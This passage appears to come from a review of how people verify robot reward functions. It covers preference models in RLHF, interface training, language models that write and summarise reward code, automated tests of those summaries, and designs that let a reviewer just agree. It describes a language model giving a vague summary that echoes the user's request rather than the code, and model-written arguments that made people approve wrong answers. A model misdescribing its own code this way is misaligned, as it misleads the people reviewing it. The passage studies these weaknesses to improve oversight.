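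She will prefer the route through the flowers if she judges by the reward collected so far (partial return), and the detour if she judges by the quality of the decisions (regret). A program that assumes the wrong measure will draw the wrong conclusion from her answer. Knox and colleagues found that people's choices in the van task fitted regret somewhat better than partial return, which most systems that learn from such choices assume.

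In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked whether an interface could get people to use whichever measure the program assumes. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a program learns from choices like these.) They tried displaying each clip's partial return or regret, training people to apply one measure, and changing only the wording of the question.

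Displaying the numbers and training people both brought their choices close to whichever measure the researchers intended. Changing the question had a smaller and less consistent effect. In a follow-up, the researchers trained people in one task and had them apply the training in another. People's choices in the new task didn't follow one of the measures at all, and the researchers suspect the whole procedure was too tiring.

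These results give some hope that people can learn to consider what would happen after a clip ends. They also show how much people's stated preferences depend on the interface, even when their values haven't changed. But people who learn the lesson on one park may not be able to apply it to another.

Displaying the numbers could do more harm than good when the goal is to find errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the display as a proof of concept, because systems that learn rewards from people don't have the true reward function needed to calculate the numbers. Someone approving a finished reward function has a function to calculate them from, but it is the one under review. With the typing error in the code, the screen would show a shortfall of 0 for the route through the flowers and 1.7 for the detour. If the gardener has learned to prefer the smaller number, she will choose the route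 through the flowers and appear to confirm the faulty function.

### Rewards written and summarised by language models

A language model can write a reward function from a description of the task, as the systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* do, and it can also describe existing code in plain words. The gardener could then ask for a robot that avoids the tulips unless the detour is long, and read a summary of the resulting code. She wouldn't have to read the notation, but the model could make mistakes when turning her request into code or when describing that code in English.

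Suppose the model writes −0.3 for flowers and then summarizes the code as "The robot avoids the tulips unless the detour is long." This matches her request word for word, but it is too vague to be clearly false, because the robot does avoid the tulips when the detour adds no penalty. If her request is still in the model's context, the summary may be based more on the request than on the code. She would then learn little about the code by comparing the summary with her request.

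People are unlikely to make up for this by reading carefully. Siu and colleagues found no significant benefit from translating specifications into English. In Palod and colleagues' study, arguments written by a language model made people more willing to approve both right and wrong answers.

A language model can also affect which questions a person gets. In a simulated version of the coffee task, *Robots That Know What to Ask* used GPT-5.2 to decide which of eight features mattered. The researchers asked it whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary, and told it to answer no if this was unclear. The robot never asked about the features the model ruled out. The filter worked well with simulated users who had ordinary concerns about laptops and spilled coffee. A gardener with an unusual concern, such as a patch of weeds she keeps for the bees, might never be asked about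 it.

Test cases can expose a false summary, and a program can do most of the testing. Each claim has to be precise enough to test, so "avoids the tulips" would have to become "loses 3 points for every flower square." The program then finds a step to which the claim applies, runs the reward code on it, and compares the result with the reward the summary implies. Here the summary implies −4 for a step onto flowers, but the code gives −1.3.

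If one square in 20 has flowers and the program chooses ten steps at random, there is a 60% chance that none will include flowers and the error will go unnoticed. One test for each claim is quicker and more reliable.

Tests based on the summary can't reveal what it leaves out, though. If the code also contains a rule, left over from an old experiment, that gives 2 extra points for every step east, every claim in the summary could still pass tests that use only steps north, south and west. The program therefore also needs at least one test for each term in the code, to check that the summary accounts for it. A neural network has no such list of terms, so somebody has to invent unusual inputs, as Michaud and colleagues did when they removed the goal from their images.

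None of this requires the gardener's judgement. The tests check fidelity, so she can spend her time on validation, looking at what the robot would do in cases where her wishes and the code are most likely to conflict.

### Finding a fault or only agreeing

People in several of the experiments found it easier to approve something sound than to reject something faulty. It therefore matters whether a person can complete a procedure just by going along with it:

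| Design | What the person does | Can she just agree? | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | Judges a stated trade-off | Yes | Indirect, from Sukkerd and colleagues |
| Value alignment verification | Settles the answers before the robot responds | No | The exact version assumes an idealised person |
| REVEALE | Approves or rejects explanations | Yes | Its results assume accurate feedback |
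| Naming the doubtful feature | Demonstrates or chooses with that feature in mind | She can accept a wrong diagnosis | Two studies with 12 people each, always with the right feature |
| Reward coaching | Responds to a correction | Yes, and the design encourages it | 26 people, with a robot that was always right |
| Interface training | Applies a measure she has learned | Yes, if the numbers come from the function under review | Improved consistency, with no test of error detection |
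| Language-model summary | Reads a description | Yes | Indirect, from studies of other kinds of text |

Only value alignment verification has the person give her own answers before she sees the robot's. A program then compares the two sets and reports any difference, so she doesn't have to find faults herself. This seems a better use of her time, since people are bad at searching for errors and too ready to confirm that there are none.

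Other designs could easily use the same idea. Before reading that the robot will cross a square of tulips to save 30 seconds, the gardener could be asked, "How much time would the robot have to save before you would let it cross?" If she says 40 seconds and the code implies 30, the difference may not matter, but if the code implies 3, someone should look into it. The salient contrasts in Solomon and colleagues' study could work the same way if people chose the better route before learning which policy was new.

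Her answers would be rough, so the designer would have to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. If the margin were too small, engineers would waste time on false alarms and might start to ignore her, but if it were too large, a penalty of 2 would pass for a penalty of 3. She also can't commit to an answer if nobody asks the question, so the picnic blanket problem would still go unnoticed unless somebody, perhaps the gardener herself, thought to put it on the list.
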